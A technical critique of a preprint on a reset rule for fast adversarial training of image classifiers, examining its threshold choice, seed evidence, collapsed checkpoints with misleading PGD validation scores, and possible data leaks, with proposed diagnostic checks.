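When a collapse is visible, ordinary checkpoint selection keeps an earlier checkpoint but loses anything the network could have learned afterwards. Pan's reset rule is meant to save the run instead, using PGD validation accuracy to detect the collapse. The rule is added to a single-step method that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

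1. After epoch $t$, measure the PGD-10 accuracy $p_t$ of the current weights on the 1,000 validation images.
2. Calculate how far it is below the best score so far, $g_t = \max_{s \le t} p_s - p_t$.
3. If $g_t$ is more than 8 points, replace the current weights with their running average and continue training.
4. Leave at least three epochs between resets, and allow no more than five in the whole run.

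The alarm takes no extra computation if the trainer already scores every epoch to select a checkpoint.

#### The threshold

Over 600 epochs of healthy training, validation accuracy was never more than 6.5 points below its best. In every collapse, accuracy at the first abnormal epoch was at least 9.6 points below its best. Pan chose a threshold of 8 points, the middle of that gap.

For one seed, the choice of threshold made a large difference. Runs with thresholds of 8 and 10 were identical through epoch 18. With a threshold of 8, the alarm went off at the first abnormal epoch, and the final network had 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, after the running average had started to deteriorate, and the final accuracy was 7.94%. The first abnormal drop must have been between 9.6 and 10 points.

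The gap is also small relative to the sampling error. With a standard error of about one point, a true drop of 9.6 points would appear as less than 8 points about 5% of the time.

A lower threshold looks safer because a missed alarm does much more harm than an unnecessary reset. The missed alarm lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 43 points. With a threshold of 3, three runs had two, five and three unnecessary resets and still ended between 49.90% and 50.54%, compared with 50.43% to 50.72% for all four runs with a threshold of 5.

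#### How many runs it rescued

Two of the four CIFAR-10 runs without the rule collapsed, and none of the four with it did, but that comparison overstates the evidence for the rule. Only the run with seed 2 had resets (three according to the text, four according to the results table). Seed 1 collapsed without the rule and did not collapse with it, even though the rule never triggered in that run.

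The probable explanation is that the random numbers were disturbed, which can change which seeds collapse. In this comparison, the rule rescued one run, and the other seems to have avoided collapse by chance. A control experiment supports the reset itself, since resetting the weights at epoch 18 without any alarm gave 49.99% on a seed that otherwise collapsed.

Pan acknowledges in a single-author preprint that the experiments used few seeds, with four each on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and three on Tiny-ImageNet. If each run collapses with probability $q$, the chance that all four runs survive is $(1-q)^4$, which is still 5% when $q$ is 53%. Four runs without a collapse therefore do not rule out a collapse rate as high as the rate without the rule. The alarm never went off in the main experiments on the two harder datasets, so those experiments do not test it.

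Pan also found the strengths of the output penalties by small sweeps on each dataset, and describes the theory behind the rule as informal.

The rule also works only if the running average stays robust. In plain FGSM training, the average eventually deteriorates too. There the rule reached only 38.34% under AutoAttack, close to the 37.28% that Pan and Yao measured for FGSM training in their benchmark.

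### Two collapsed networks with good validation scores

The first failure came from a run without the cap of five resets. The selected checkpoint had 43.2% PGD accuracy on the validation images but, according to Pan's appendix, only 7.5% under AutoAttack. (The table of results gives 15.14% for a run without the cap. With either figure, the validation score is at least 28 points higher.)

This checkpoint had 74.0% accuracy under FGSM, but the cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD was only 0.055, which revealed the problem. Pan suggests multiplying the validation score by this cosine, which reduces the checkpoint's score from 43.2 to 2.4. A healthy checkpoint with 55% PGD-10 accuracy and a cosine of 0.8 would score 44.

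Multiplying PGD accuracy by the cosine could also change the ranking of healthy checkpoints whose cosines differ for harmless reasons. Trainers can avoid this by rejecting checkpoints with a very low cosine and ranking the rest by PGD accuracy alone.

The second failure was the seed 1 run without the reset rule. This was the collapsed network whose high clean accuracy should have raised suspicion. Its accuracy was 59.2% under PGD-10 on the validation images, but 25.6% under PGD-50 and 7.57% under AutoAttack on the test images. Its cosine of 0.854 also looked healthy, so its combined score would have been 50.6, higher than that of the healthy example. The reset rule could not have helped, because the validation score never fell.

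### Whether the network memorized the validation images

Pan attributes the second failure to the network having memorized the validation distribution. This is hard to reconcile with the training procedure, which never updates the weights using the held-out images, so the network should have no way to learn them.

Choosing the checkpoint by its validation score can explain very little of the 33.6-point difference. Choosing the best of a hundred equally good checkpoints inflates a score on 1,000 images by about 1.8 points. The validation images did not influence training through resets either, because the run had none. If "distribution" means the general kind of image in CIFAR-10, the test images belong to it too.

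#### The difference between the attacks

The two figures come from different attacks, PGD-10 on the validation images and PGD-50 on the test images. Pan gives no PGD-10 accuracy on the test images for either collapsed network. The extra 40 steps matter little for a healthy network but can matter more for a collapsed one.

Pan and Yao's results for ELLE, where at least one of three runs probably collapsed, allow a rough estimate of a collapsed run's accuracy. If only one run collapsed and the other two had equal accuracy under each attack, the collapsed run's accuracy was $2/\sqrt{3}$ standard deviations below the mean. Its accuracy would then be about 46.7% under PGD-10, 37.0% under PGD-50 and 3.3% under AutoAttack. The same calculation gives the healthy runs 47.1% under both AutoAttack and constraint relaxation, and this agreement makes the assumption more credible.

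In that collapsed run, 40 more steps lowered accuracy by about ten points. A similar effect would leave roughly 24 of Pan's 33.6 points unexplained.

Independent results for NuAT, a single-step method from which Pan borrowed one of the output penalties, point the same way. Teymourian and colleagues measured its accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images:

| Architecture | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
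|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.32% | 35.53% | 18.60% |
| SENet-18 | 86.39% | 30.74% | 10.53% |
| Wide ResNet | 86.53% | 29.37% | 7.13% |

These networks show that PGD-10 can greatly overstate robustness even when no validation images are used. But their PGD-10 accuracy is around 30%, not 59%. If the network with seed 1 behaves similarly on test images, its validation score is more than 20 points too high, and the number of attack steps is not the main reason.

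#### A data leak and other possibilities

A data leak could produce such a score. If an indexing error put the validation images into the training set, or if the training set contained near-copies of them, the validation score would partly measure performance on training images. A leak in the shared code should also raise the validation scores of healthy runs, so a quick first check would be to compare those runs' PGD-10 accuracy on validation and test images.

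The two figures might also come from different batch-normalization settings or from different weights, since each run has both current and averaged weights. The published results don't rule out these errors or a leak.

Four checks on the saved network and its data would settle most of this:

1. Run PGD-10, PGD-50 and AutoAttack on the same weights, in the same mode, for the validation images, the test images and 1,000 training images.
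2. Measure clean accuracy on the validation images. A value near 92.6%, as on the test images, would count against memorization, and a value near the clean accuracy on training images would support it.
3. Compare the training and validation images pixel by pixel, and search for near-copies.
4. Repeat the training with a second set of 1,000 held-out images that the program does not read until the end.

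The first check separates the main explanations:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| PGD-10 accuracy is near 59% on the test images too | PGD-10 is too weak for this network |
| Accuracy is high on training and validation images but low on test images, under every attack | A data leak or near-copies |
| Repeating the validation attack on the saved weights does not give 59% | The two published figures come from different weights or settings |

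The fourth check would need several seeds, because changing the training set also changes which runs collapse. If a collapsed network scored well on the first held-out set and poorly on the second, information about the first set must have leaked into training.

Pan may already have part of the answer. Pan's AutoAttack tests on 500 validation images included one collapsed seed, but the paper reports only a rank correlation of 0.386 for it. If that was seed 1, its AutoAttack accuracy would show whether the network really resisted strong attacks on those images.

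The reason PGD-10 missed the collapse also affects how a trainer should test a shortlist. If PGD-10 was too weak, running AutoAttack on the validation images would reveal the collapse. If the validation images had leaked into training, the network might also withstand AutoAttack on them, and only images from outside both sets would reveal it.
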